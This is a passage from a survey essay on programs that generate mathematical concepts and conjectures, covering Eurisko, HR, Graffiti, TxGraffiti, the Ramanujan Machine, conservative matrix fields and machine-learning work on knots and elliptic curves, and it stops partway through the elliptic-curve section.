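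In mathematics, Eurisko began with about 200 concepts and 50 general heuristics. Lenat and two colleagues had condensed most of AM's heuristics into those 50. In 500 hours, Eurisko considered another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, a judgment that people later confirmed. Eleven were useful new heuristics, such as looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. But Lenat reported, "sadly", that none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

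Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew (100) after the first hit.

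Other people saw the tournaments, and the journalist George Johnson wrote about the 1981 win, noting that the program had "some help from its inventor". Lenat looked through the results after every 12 hours or so of running, deleted heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded good ones. He put the credit at about 60% for himself and 40% for Eurisko, but nobody else seems to have been in a position to check that estimate. By Lenat's account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, but it had found loopholes in a rulebook rather than principles of naval strategy.

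Eurisko could also add slots, which Lenat compared to extending a vocabulary. While designing computer chips, for instance, Eurisko divided an overcrowded slot for a device's parts into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. This made later work easier, but the new slots only sorted existing entries by differences in format that the program could already detect.

### HR's production rules

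HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, is much easier to examine. Instead of hundreds of heuristics, it has a handful of production rules, fixed operations that turn one or two existing concepts into a new one. Colton, Bundy and Walsh (1999), in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, specify eight:

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Keeps objects for which something suitable exists | From "n = a × a" to "n is a square" |
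| Forall | Keeps objects for which a relation always holds | From "these nodes are linked" to "every node is linked to every other" |
| Match | Makes two entries equal | From "n = a × b" to "n = a × a" |
| Negate | Takes whatever fails the test | From "even" to "odd" |
| Conjunct | Requires two conditions at once | From "a divides n" and "a is prime" to "a is a prime divisor of n" |
| Size | Counts | From "a divides n" to "the number of divisors of n" |
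| Split | Fixes a value | From "the number of divisors of n" to "n has exactly 2 divisors" |
| Compose | Applies a function to an entry | From "the number of divisors of n" to "the number of divisors of that number" |

HR stores every concept in two forms, a definition and a table of examples. Each rule operates on both, so they stay consistent. HR scores the resulting concepts and builds on those with the highest scores.

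Suppose HR starts from the concept "a divides n". The concept's table has a row for each number and each of its divisors: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1), (3, 3), (4, 1), (4, 2), (4, 4) and so on. The size rule counts the rows for each n, which gives a second table for "t is the number of divisors of n": (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. The conjunct rule keeps only the rows that appear in both tables. It keeps (2, 2), because 2 has two divisors and 2 divides 2, but drops (4, 3), because 4 has three divisors and 3 doesn't divide 4. The exists rule then removes the second column, leaving the numbers that are divisible by their number of divisors.

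| n | Divisors | How many | Does that divide n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 | No |
| 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 9 | 1, 3, 9 | 3 | Yes |
| 10 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 | No |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 6 | Yes |

The sequence continues 18, 24, 36. It was missing from the *Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, a large online collection, and a literature search found nothing, so Colton and colleagues thought it was new and named the numbers refactorable. They later discovered that Kennedy and Cooper had defined these numbers in 1990.

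The concept was still useful because it led to theorems. HR conjectured from its examples that a refactorable number always leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. People proved this, and also that every odd refactorable number is a square. The divisors of n come in pairs, a with n/a, except that the square root of a square is paired with itself, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. If n is odd and refactorable, its number of divisors divides n and is therefore odd, so n is a square. Odd squares always leave remainder 1 when divided by 8, which rules out remainders of 3, 5 and 7.

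The only case left is a remainder of 6. A number with that remainder is twice some odd number m, and has twice as many divisors as m. If the number is refactorable, then m is too, so m is an odd square. But twice an odd square leaves a remainder of 2, so no refactorable number leaves a remainder of 6. HR had found a pattern in the remainders, and most of it follows from the theorem about squares, which came from people.

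### How much of this was HR's doing

HR has a better claim to novelty in its integer sequences. By 1999 the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had accepted eight of them, and Colton and colleagues believed that seven were new. *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) reports that seventeen had been accepted. In one ten-minute run, starting from integers, divisors and multiplication, HR produced 233 sequences. The encyclopedia already had 51 of them, including the primes, squares and cubes. People dismissed 45 of the others as finite or dull and thought the remaining 137 worth investigating.

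That is a high success rate, but Colton and colleagues attribute it partly to having derived the production rules from the kinds of concepts found in mathematics. People also did much of the selection. HR compared a sequence with those in the encyclopedia and listed possible relationships, but for one sequence it returned 3,605 candidates before filtering. People chose which sequences to pursue and proved the conjectures.

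In algebra, HR could do more of the checking itself. It worked with groups, which are collections with an operation, such as addition, that has an identity element and can be undone. If two concepts had identical tables, HR conjectured that they were equivalent and passed the conjecture to a theorem prover called OTTER. If OTTER failed to prove it, a program called MACE searched for a counterexample. For example, with only a few small groups in its tables, HR conjectured that a × b always equals b × a. MACE found a group of six elements where this is false, and HR added the group to its data, which prevented similar mistakes.

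HR could even search for a concept that met a simple requirement. Asked for one that would distinguish all groups with up to six elements, it proposed counting the triples (a, b, c) for which a × b = c and b × c = a. The eight such groups all have different counts (1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 18). Colton and colleagues were surprised that such a simple function worked. The result was impressive, but the request was already exact. A program could check any answer against a list of groups, whereas nobody can check a proposed definition of "agent" this way.

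### Why the vocabulary stays fixed

AM and HR produce conjectures and build new definitions by combining existing ones. These definitions can be useful and unexpected, but none goes beyond what the starting terms and rules could already express. Every rule in HR defines its output in terms of its inputs, so anyone can unpack a new term until only the starting terms and the rules' operations are left. Running HR for longer gives longer definitions but no new basic terms. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents FERMAT, a system that generalises HR's rules but builds its definitions in the same way.

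Colton and colleagues took 20 definitions from a group theory textbook and found that HR had reinvented nine of them. Of the 11 it missed, seven needed a better treatment of subgroups, which are groups inside groups, and four needed concepts from outside group theory.

The limit depends partly on the terms the program starts with. Mathematicians can define nearly everything they study in terms of sets, so a program with a rich enough version of set theory could in principle express almost all of mathematics. With better starting terms, HR would probably have found more of the textbook's concepts. But AM's decline shows that a definition can be expressible and still be far too long for this kind of search to find. An explication also needs something outside the formal system to be faithful to, and a larger vocabulary does not provide that.

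AM's test for "same size" in effect pairs off the members of two lists, as Cantor's famous definition does for infinite collections. But AM used the test only on finite lists, to get numbers, and the program contained no puzzle about infinity for the definition to solve.

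## Programs that search for conjectures in numerical data: Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine

AM and HR had to create concepts before they could make conjectures about them. With other programs, people supply quantities that mathematicians already study, and the program only looks for relations between them. Such a program needs a fixed form of statement (such as "this number is never larger than that one"), a store of data to check statements against, and a filter to discard most of the statements that pass. The filter is usually the hard part. Hao Wang's Program II was generating formulas of logic by the late 1950s, and Davila (2024) recounts in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* that picking out the interesting ones was already a central difficulty.

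### Graffiti and the Dalmatian heuristic

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. An invariant is a number computed from a graph, such as its number of edges. Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti in the mid-1980s to make conjectures about how such numbers limit one another. DeLaVina, a student of Fajtlowicz who worked on the program in the early 1990s, writes in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that Fajtlowicz mainly wanted to understand what makes a conjecture good.

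The 1980s version of Graffiti used a table with a row for each graph and a column for each invariant. The table could hold about 200 of each, though Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs. The program listed every inequality of a few simple forms, such as I ≤ J and I ≤ J + K, that no graph in the table contradicted, and then deleted most of them. One heuristic removed any conjecture that followed from two others, as A ≤ C follows from A ≤ B and B ≤ C. Another removed a conjecture about a special class of graphs if it also held for the rest of the table, because then the restriction added nothing.

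Around 1991 Fajtlowicz replaced this with the *Dalmatian heuristic*. The user picks an invariant, and the program generates possible bounds on it one at a time. It keeps a bound only if the bound holds for every stored graph and is tighter than all the bounds kept so far for at least one of those graphs.

Suppose the user wants lower bounds on the *independence number*, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The store holds four graphs: a path of four vertices (P4), a ring of five (C5), four vertices all joined to each other (K4), and a star with one centre and three arms (K1,3). The *matching number* in the table is the largest number of edges that share no vertices. The *radius* is the smallest number of steps within which some vertex reaches all the others. *Local independence* is the largest number of neighbours of a single vertex that have no edges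 between them.

| Quantity | P4 | C5 | K4 | K1,3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | (the target) |
| Average distance | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Keep |
| Vertices minus twice the matching number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Keep, better for the star |
| The constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Reject, never better |
| Radius | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Keep, better for P4 and C5 |
| Local independence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep, better for the star |

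Once the program has the radius, it no longer needs average distance for any of the four graphs, so it moves average distance to a reserve list in case someone refutes the newer bound. Local independence then makes the other bounds redundant too, since it equals the independence number for every stored graph. The program stops when its bounds together give the exact value for every stored graph, so it stops here. It has in effect conjectured that the independence number always equals local independence. A path of five vertices refutes this, because its independence number is 3 and its local independence is 2. The user would add that path to the store and run the program again.

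All the bounds in the table are true of every connected graph, but they differ greatly in depth, which the heuristic doesn't measure. The second has a one-line proof: if an edge joined two of the vertices that a largest matching leaves unmatched, we could add that edge to get a larger matching. The first was one of Graffiti's earliest conjectures, and Fan Chung published a proof of it in 1988.

### What became of Graffiti's conjectures

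By the early 2000s Graffiti's conjectures had inspired about eighty papers, by DeLaVina's count, and parts of five doctoral theses. Mathematicians with no stake in the program worked on them, including Paul Erdős, László Lovász and Noga Alon. One conjecture from about 1992 says that the average distance in a connected graph is at most half the size of its largest bipartite part, meaning a part whose vertices split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Marcotte, in *Average Distance and Maximum Induced Forest*, describes a proof of a stronger result, which replaces the bipartite part with a forest (a graph without cycles). Every forest is bipartite, so the new bound is at least as tight.

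Those papers came from a small, selected part of the output. DeLaVina later reran the 1980s version on triangle-free graphs and checked 61 of its conjectures against about 22,500 small graphs. The check refuted 42. Of the other 19, eight were trivially true and two had easy proofs, which left nine. In another rerun, DeLaVina sent Fajtlowicz 92 conjectures that were neither known nor obviously dull, and within half an hour he had marked five as worth announcing. He had explained in the 1980s that he announced so few because he couldn't estimate their value and didn't want to circulate true but trivial ones. So the program's author, who had set out to learn what makes a conjecture good, was still doing much of the selection himself.

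All of Graffiti's announced conjectures relate quantities that people had defined. But for a short time in 1990, a version called Whatever made its own classes of graphs, somewhat as HR did. If two expressions were equal for a large enough share of the stored graphs, the program could treat those graphs as a new class and make conjectures about it. One class it found contains the graphs whose smallest eigenvalue occurs only once (eigenvalues are numbers computed from the table of which vertices are joined). The previous version had already produced too many conjectures, and Whatever produced even more. Fajtlowicz soon turned to the Dalmatian idea. None of Whatever's conjectures appears in *Written on the Wall*, the public list of Graffiti's conjectures.

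### TxGraffiti

Randy Davila has been developing TxGraffiti, a successor to Graffiti, since 2016. It uses a fixed table of a few hundred graphs, which Davila chose over several years because they are extreme cases or had served as counterexamples. TxGraffiti starts with a template, usually a straight line, and calculates the coefficients that best fit the data, whereas Graffiti's other descendants built formulas and then tested them.

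Davila illustrates the method with nine small graphs. Four of them are *regular*, which means that every vertex has the same number of neighbours.

| Regular graph | Matching number | Independence number |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of four | 2 | 2 |
| K4 | 2 | 1 |
| K4,4 (two groups of four, with every cross-pair joined) | 4 | 4 |

To find an upper bound on the independence number α from the matching number μ, the program searches for a line α ≤ mμ + b that no graph violates and that has the smallest total gap between the bound and the true value of α. Here m = 1 and b = 0, which gives α ≤ μ. This bound is exact for three of the four graphs. TxGraffiti ranks its conjectures by this count, called the *touch number*, and then applies a one-pass version of the Dalmatian heuristic in ranked order. It drops any bound that is exact only for graphs the earlier bounds already cover.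 The exception is a bound that is exact for precisely the same graphs as one of the earlier bounds, which it keeps as an alternative formula.

TxGraffiti conjectured from its full table that α ≤ μ in every regular graph with at least one edge. Mathematicians proved the conjecture, which can be proved with a short argument. Suppose each vertex has r neighbours, and take any independent set. Any k vertices in the set have kr edges leading to vertices outside it. Each outside vertex is on at most r of these edges, so the k vertices have at least k neighbours in total. By Philip Hall's theorem, we can therefore pair every vertex in the independent set with a different neighbour. These pairs form a matching as large as the set.

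The result is useful because the independence number of a large graph is very hard to find in general, while computers can find the matching number quickly. It seems surprising that nobody had stated such a simple relation between two basic quantities. The proof also led to a version for all connected graphs, δα ≤ Δμ, where δ and Δ are the smallest and largest numbers of neighbours that any vertex has. In a regular graph, δ and Δ are equal, so they cancel.

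People often do this kind of generalising. In another case, TxGraffiti conjectured a bound with the factor 2/3 for graphs in which no vertex has more than three neighbours. Davila guessed that the 3 in the fraction came from this limit, replaced 2/3 with 2/Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any vertex, and proved the result for all connected graphs. The template allows a constant such as 2/3 but cannot express how it depends on Δ.

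Other conjectures have been harder to prove. Several concern *zero forcing*, a process that starts with some vertices blue and the rest white. A blue vertex with exactly one white neighbour turns that neighbour blue, and the zero forcing number Z is the smallest number of initial blue vertices that can turn the whole graph blue. TxGraffiti conjectured that Z ≤ α + 1 for every connected graph other than K4 in which no vertex has more than three neighbours. Mathematicians have proved special cases and found infinitely many graphs for which Z equals α + 1, but Davila still lists the general statement as open.

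Davila, Henning and Pepper were among those who proved and generalised several of the program's conjectures about independence, domination and matching. Because Davila was involved, these papers are weaker evidence of uptake than Chung's.

*The Optimist* (2024) presents a successor that is meant to lead to fully automated research in graph theory. A newer software package, released by Davila and a collaborator by 2025, can also fit bounds that use several invariants at once. The public website still defaults to bounds with one invariant, because experts found the longer formulas harder to interpret and less likely to suggest a proof, even when they were more accurate. The program works only with the columns in its table, and someone has to choose those. A user can, for instance, add the product of two invariants as a new column.

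### The Ramanujan Machine

The same approach works for constants such as π and e. *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019), by Gal Raayoni, Shahar Gottlieb and colleagues at the Technion in Israel, describes programs that look for new formulas for them. *Nature* published the work in 2021. The fixed form here is the continued fraction, in which each denominator contains another fraction. One of the results is

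e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

We can check it by cutting it off at successive depths:

- 4
- 4 − 1/5 = 3.8
- 4 − 1/(5 − 2/6) ≈ 3.7857
- 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/7)) ≈ 3.7845
- one level further ≈ 3.78443

The true value is about 3.78442. The formula is called a *polynomial* continued fraction because polynomials give the numbers at each level. At depth n, the fraction subtracts n divided by the quantity n + 4 minus the next level. A program can therefore represent an infinite formula with a few whole numbers and search over those numbers.

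The more successful of the two search algorithms, *Meet-in-the-Middle*, calculates many simple expressions in a constant, such as e/(e − 2), and many continued fractions, all to a modest number of digits. It then looks for values that appear in both lists. If each list has a million entries, comparing every pair would take a trillion comparisons, but looking up each value from one list in the other takes only about a million lookups. Some matches are coincidences, so the program recalculates them to many more digits and keeps those that still agree.

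The second algorithm, *Descent and Repel*, temporarily lets the unknown whole numbers take any value. It starts from many points and moves each one to reduce the mismatch between the two sides. The points also push each other apart so that they cover more ground, and a further step moves them towards whole numbers.

Neither algorithm proves the formulas it finds. Agreement to hundreds of digits makes a formula almost certain but doesn't explain why it is true. In 2021, team member Yaron Hadad told Live Science that the project had produced more than 100 conjectures and that people had proved several dozen (*New AI 'Ramanujan Machine' uncovers hidden patterns in numbers*).

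### How much was new

Some mathematicians criticized the project. One called it an intellectual fraud in a 2019 blog post. In Selsam and Commelin's *Ramanujan Machine* (2021), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Johan Commelin linked to the post and said that the team had caused resentment "by completely overhyping their results". The referees' reports, which *Nature* released as a *Peer Review File* (2021), contain a more specific version of this complaint. One referee noted that the paper labelled many formulas "new and proven", including one for 4/(π − 2), although the proof was often just a special case of a continued fraction due to Gauss. The referee also thought the problem was elementary, with a search space so small that exhaustive search was bound to work well.

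The complaint about novelty was largely right. The project's website, Ramanujan Machine, records that a formula posted in March 2021 turned out a month later to be equivalent to one in a textbook appendix. Comparing numbers can show that a formula is correct to hundreds of digits, but not whether it follows from a theorem published in 1813.

In reply, the team pointed to formulas that nobody had derived from known results, especially for Catalan's constant (1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − 1/7² + …, about 0.916). They also followed the referee's suggestion to look for more efficient formulas, and found some that broke two records. One was for how closely fractions approach the constant relative to the size of their denominators. If the error of p/q is about 1/q^μ, a larger μ is better, and a sequence of different fractions with μ above 1 would prove the constant irrational. The best proven μ had been about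 0.524, and the best conjectured one 0.554. The new formula reached about 0.567, which is still far from proving irrationality.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, whose group had proved and generalised some of the conjectures, defended the work in *The Ramanujan Machine is a Harbinger of Mathematics becoming a Science again* (2021). He compared its critics to the owner of a chess-playing dog who won't call the dog a genius because it usually loses. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the work is worthless, but it doesn't support the claim that the formulas were new. For anyone interested in new concepts, what people then did with the formulas matters more than the formulas themselves.

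### From formulas to a concept

With a large collection of formulas available, the team could look for properties that they shared. The first was *factorial reduction*. Take a formula for π that goes back to the seventeenth century:

4/π = 1 + 1²/(2 + 3²/(2 + 5²/(2 + …)))

If we cut this off after ten steps and turn it into a single fraction in the standard way, the numerator is 13,749,310,575. The numerator and denominator have a common factor of 945, and cancelling it leaves a numerator of 14,549,535. In most polynomial continued fractions, the numerator and denominator still grow about as fast as factorials after cancelling, but in the formulas that the team checked for constants such as π and Catalan's constant, they grew only exponentially.

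Elimelech, David and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants*, used factorial reduction as a new filter. A program can test a continued fraction for this property without knowing which constant the fraction might equal, which lets many computers search separately without repeating each other's work. This mattered because the search spaces are huge. If the two polynomials have degrees 5 and 10 and coefficients between −10 and 10, there are about 3 × 10²² combinations. Volunteers lent more than 5,000 personal computers, and the search found hundreds of formulas. Many of them belonged to families whose members differed only in the value of one parameter.

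Studying these families led the team to define the *conservative matrix field*. A matrix here is a 2 × 2 block of numbers, written below with a semicolon between its rows. Imagine a grid of points (x, y). Every step to the right has a matrix M_X(x, y), and every step up has a matrix M_Y(x, y). To follow a path, we multiply its matrices in order. The field is *conservative* if going right and then up always gives the same product as going up and then right:

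M_X(x, y) · M_Y(x + 1, y) = M_Y(x, y) · M_X(x, y + 1)

The product then depends only on where a path starts and ends. The name comes from physics, where the work needed to lift a weight doesn't depend on the route.

One such field is for ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, which is about 1.202057. Its matrices are

- M_X = [0, −x⁶; 1, x³ + (x + 1)³ + 2y(y − 1)(2x + 1)]
- M_Y = [−(x − y)(x² − xy + y²), −x⁶; 1, (x + y)(x² + xy + y²)]

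From (1, 1) to (2, 2) there are two shortest routes:

- Right, then up: [0, −1; 1, 9] · [−3, −64; 1, 21] = [−1, −21; 6, 125]
- Up, then right: [0, −1; 1, 6] · [0, −1; 1, 21] = [−1, −21; 6, 125]

To approximate ζ(3), we multiply on the left by a fixed starting matrix, [1, 1; 0, 1], which gives [5, 104; 6, 125]. Dividing the lower left entry by the upper left one gives 6/5, or 1.2.

Different directions correspond to different formulas. Four steps to the right give the first four terms of the sum, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64, or about 1.1777. Four steps up a staircase (right, up, right, up) give 351/292, or about 1.202055, which differs from ζ(3) by two millionths. The staircase produces the sequence of fractions that Roger Apéry used in 1978 to prove that ζ(3) is irrational. In the matrix field, Apéry's formula and the plain sum, which had looked very different, are two directions on the same grid.

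The concept also raises questions that nobody could have asked about a list of separate formulas, such as which direction converges fastest and whether all formulas for a constant come from one field. Elimelech and colleagues conjecture that they may all come from one field. They also found that moving the starting point by a fraction of a step can lead to a different constant. For example, starting points half a step apart in the same field give π and √2.

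### Unifying formulas for π

In *From Euler to AI*, Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on published formulas for π. They used software to search the source files of 455,050 papers for these formulas.

| What remained | How they selected it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical expressions | Text-matching rules | 278,242,506 |
| Expressions containing π | Text-matching rules | 121,662 |
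| Apparent formulas for calculating π | The language model GPT-4o mini | 3,367 |
| Sums and continued fractions among them | The language model GPT-4o | 1,656 |
| Confirmed formulas | Code written by GPT-4o, then a numerical check | 385 |
| Different formulas in standard form | Algebra software | 153 |

The last step shows how often the same formula appears in different forms. For example, one paper gives π/2 as the sum of n!/(1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2n + 1)) from n = 0, and another gives it as the sum of 2ⁿ/(n · C(2n, n)) from n = 1, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. The two sums have the same terms, starting with 1 + 1/3 + 2/15 + 2/35.

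Less obvious relations need a proof. The formulas π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … and π − 3 = 1/(1·2·3) − 1/(2·3·5) + 1/(3·4·7) − … have different standard forms. But 1/(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)) equals 1/n + 1/(n + 1) − 4/(2n + 1). In the alternating sum, the first two parts cancel down to 1 and the last part gives π − 4 by the first formula, so the total is π − 3. Raz and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds such relations automatically. It represents the two formulas as sequences of matrices, A(n) and B(n), and looks for a third sequence, U(n), that converts one into the other, so that A(n) · U(n + 1) = U(n) · B(n). Two parallel paths in a matrix field are related in the same way.

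The algorithm proved that 360 of the 385 formulas (94%) are related to others. It placed 166 of the 385 (43%) in a single three-dimensional matrix field for π, including formulas by Brouncker, Euler and Gauss and one that the Ramanujan Machine had found. It also proved that a series Ramanujan published in 1914 is equivalent to one from a 2020 paper. The conjecture that one field contains every formula remains unproved, but Raz and colleagues expect that a larger field and a better algorithm will include more of the formulas.

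The language models sorted formulas and translated them into code. Their output needed checking because GPT-4o sometimes misread the value a formula was supposed to have, so the team recovered the values numerically. Raz and colleagues also gave two models ten related pairs of formulas. GPT-4o produced two correct proofs and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview produced five. Current models would presumably do much better, but this tested only whether models could prove relations between given formulas, and the idea of a matrix field already existed.

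### Who formed the concept

The algorithms produced formulas, and people developed the concept of a conservative matrix field from them. They noticed the cancelling factors, used them to improve the search, saw the resemblance between families, and wrote down the condition that defines such a field. Elimelech and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which computer experiments suggest ideas to mathematicians, who then design new experiments.

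They also write that the insight came "exclusively" from the large set of formulas that the new algorithm discovered. This may be too strong. Before the volunteers' computers began searching in October 2021, the team had already described, in a reply in the *Peer Review File*, a lattice of path-invariant matrices behind their formulas for Catalan's constant. This sounds like the same structure. In the same reply, they wrote that Bill Gosper had used such matrices earlier, for other purposes, in unpublished work. The machine's formulas clearly led this team to the concept and showed how much it could organise, but Gosper had reached at least part of it without them.

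The matrix field is still the best example here of a machine's output leading to a new concept. It simplified a confusing collection of facts and has begun to attract outside researchers. After Raz and colleagues finished their paper, Jakob Obrovsky of Johannes Kepler University in Linz proposed a stronger algorithm for finding the relations between formulas.

But the concept came from studying a large collection of correct formulas, and someone trying to clarify "agent" or "optimization" has nothing comparable to study. The programs in this line of work also haven't yet had to find an organising idea themselves. *The Ramanujan Challenge for AI*, a post on Gil Kalai's blog Combinatorics and more, announced a contest that ran until August 2026. The Technion group gave AI systems ten research-level problems about formulas for constants, and the systems had to prove or derive formulas that people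 had chosen.

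## Patterns found by machine learning and turned into concepts by mathematicians

Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine can only find relations of a form that someone has chosen in advance, such as an inequality or a continued fraction. A neural network needs less guidance. It is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the formula predicts one quantity from others on known examples. If it also predicts well on new examples, the quantities must be related, even if nobody knows how. But mathematicians can't reason with a formula that contains hundreds of thousands of fitted numbers. Someone still has to work out the regularity behind the predictions and find good terms for stating it.

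### The signature of a knot

A knot in mathematics is a closed loop in space, and its invariants are quantities that stay the same however we bend the loop. Some are geometric, such as the volume and lengths that come from the natural *hyperbolic* (negatively curved) geometry of the space around most knots. Others are algebraic, such as the *signature* σ, which is an even whole number. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and few results connected them.

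Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, guessed that the geometry of a knot might predict its signature. The group, from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, calculated the signature and roughly a dozen geometric invariants for about 2.7 million knots, then trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from the invariants. On knots not used in training, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and was never wrong by more than 2.

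To find out which inputs mattered, they used *gradient saliency*. If L measures how wrong a prediction is, the score of the input x_i is

r_i = the average over all knots of |∂L/∂x_i|

An input scores highly if small changes to it make a large difference to the error. Three numbers stood out, and all of them describe the boundary of a tube around the knot. This boundary becomes a parallelogram when it is cut open and flattened. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes around it. If we lay λ along the horizontal axis, λ is a real number and μ is a complex number, so the three numbers are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network, trained on these three numbers alone, did about as well as the first.

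According to DeepMind (2021), the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby then discovered a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

Here Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. If we start on the curve that goes around the knot and walk away from it at a right angle, we will have travelled λ − sμ when we get back to the curve, where s is the slope. Because λ − sμ is at a right angle to μ, dividing it by μ gives a number with no real part, so s equals Re(λ/μ).

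Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the example of a knot with λ ≈ 27.72 and μ ≈ −1.28 + 0.51i. Its slope is about −18.6, and twice its signature is −16. The match is usually about this rough, but it holds for knots of all sizes. A linear model using only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope captured everything the network had extracted from the geometry.

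The first conjecture was that the gap is never much larger than the volume. For some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K should satisfy

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but the mathematicians then generated about 36,000 unusual knots from braids specifically to break it, and found counterexamples. A theorem in the companion paper explains why they exist. For large q, adding q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by only −8q. The gap between them therefore grows roughly in proportion to q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

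Such twisting creates very short loops in the surrounding space, which make another invariant, the *injectivity radius*, small. The corrected statement, which the team proved, takes this into account:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K)/inj(K)³

The constant c must be at least 0.23392, and the data suggest that 0.3 may be enough. A second theorem replaces the injectivity radius with a correction for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times.

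### How much the network was needed

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the paper overstated the network's role. He divided the project into eleven steps and found that machine learning mattered in two of them, showing that a relation existed and narrowing the inputs to three. With only a dozen inputs, a simple relation and nearly three million examples, conventional statistics would probably have been enough. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, credits the network with having "effectively conjectured" that the slope is about twice the signature. That is too generous, since nobody had defined the slope when the network made its predictions.

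Later experiments support Davis. By Davis's count, the original network had about 200,000 adjustable numbers. *KAN* (2024) introduced a type of network designed to be easier to interpret, which reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200. It also reports that a laboratory at Georgia Tech reached 80% with a conventional network that had only 60. Davis's objection is about the choice of tool, though. The relation had gone unnoticed in a well-studied field because nobody had compared these invariants in bulk, and a simpler method would have helped only someone who thought to compare them.

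The same paper also tried to automate the step from the three inputs to a formula. Writing μ as a + bi, it compares the results with the natural slope:

| Formula for predicting the signature | Who or what found it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λa/(a² + b²) | Mathematicians | 83.1% |
| 4.76λa/(3.09b + 6.05a² + 3.54b²) | A program, after people told it to look for a ratio | 82.8% |
| Nested exponentials, sines and tangents with about twenty fitted constants | A program | 84.0% |

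The longest formula predicts slightly better than the natural slope, but it would have been a poor basis for a theorem. In their proof, Davies and colleagues took the even number nearest to the slope and built a surface that has the knot as its edge and meets the tube at that slope. An existing theorem then let them calculate the signature from the surface. The proof depended on the slope's geometric meaning, which no measure of accuracy takes into account. The natural slope is only a composed definition, since anyone could write λ and μ out in full, but choosing that combination made the proof possible.

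Davis accepted that the network mattered more in the *Nature* paper's other result, which concerned the combinatorial invariance conjecture. This is the conjecture that a polynomial attached to two permutations depends only on the shape of a certain graph connecting them. The graphs can have 362,880 nodes, too many to study by eye. Saliency showed that edges for swaps involving the first or last item mattered unexpectedly often, although the network never received the labels that identify those edges. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into a hypercube and a smaller graph of the same kind, and to prove a formula for the polynomial in terms of the two parts. In the lecture *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?* (2026), Geordie Williamson, one of these mathematicians, lists three stages (training the network, inspecting it and finding the formula) and three durations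 (about two weeks, two months and seven months).

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Its *rank* describes how many solutions it has in fractions. Curves of rank 0 have finitely many, and all others have infinitely many. Mathematicians know no method that is sure to find the rank of every curve, but for any prime p they can easily count the solutions when only remainders after division by p matter. They record the count as

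a_p = p + 1 − (number of solutions + 1)

where the last 1 stands for an extra solution "at infinity". The curve above has 16 solutions for p = 11, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. A negative value means more solutions than usual, and number theorists have long expected curves of higher rank to have more.

In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted inputs, could use 500 values of a_p to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 with over 97% accuracy. They didn't know why it worked so well. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) recounts that Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out.

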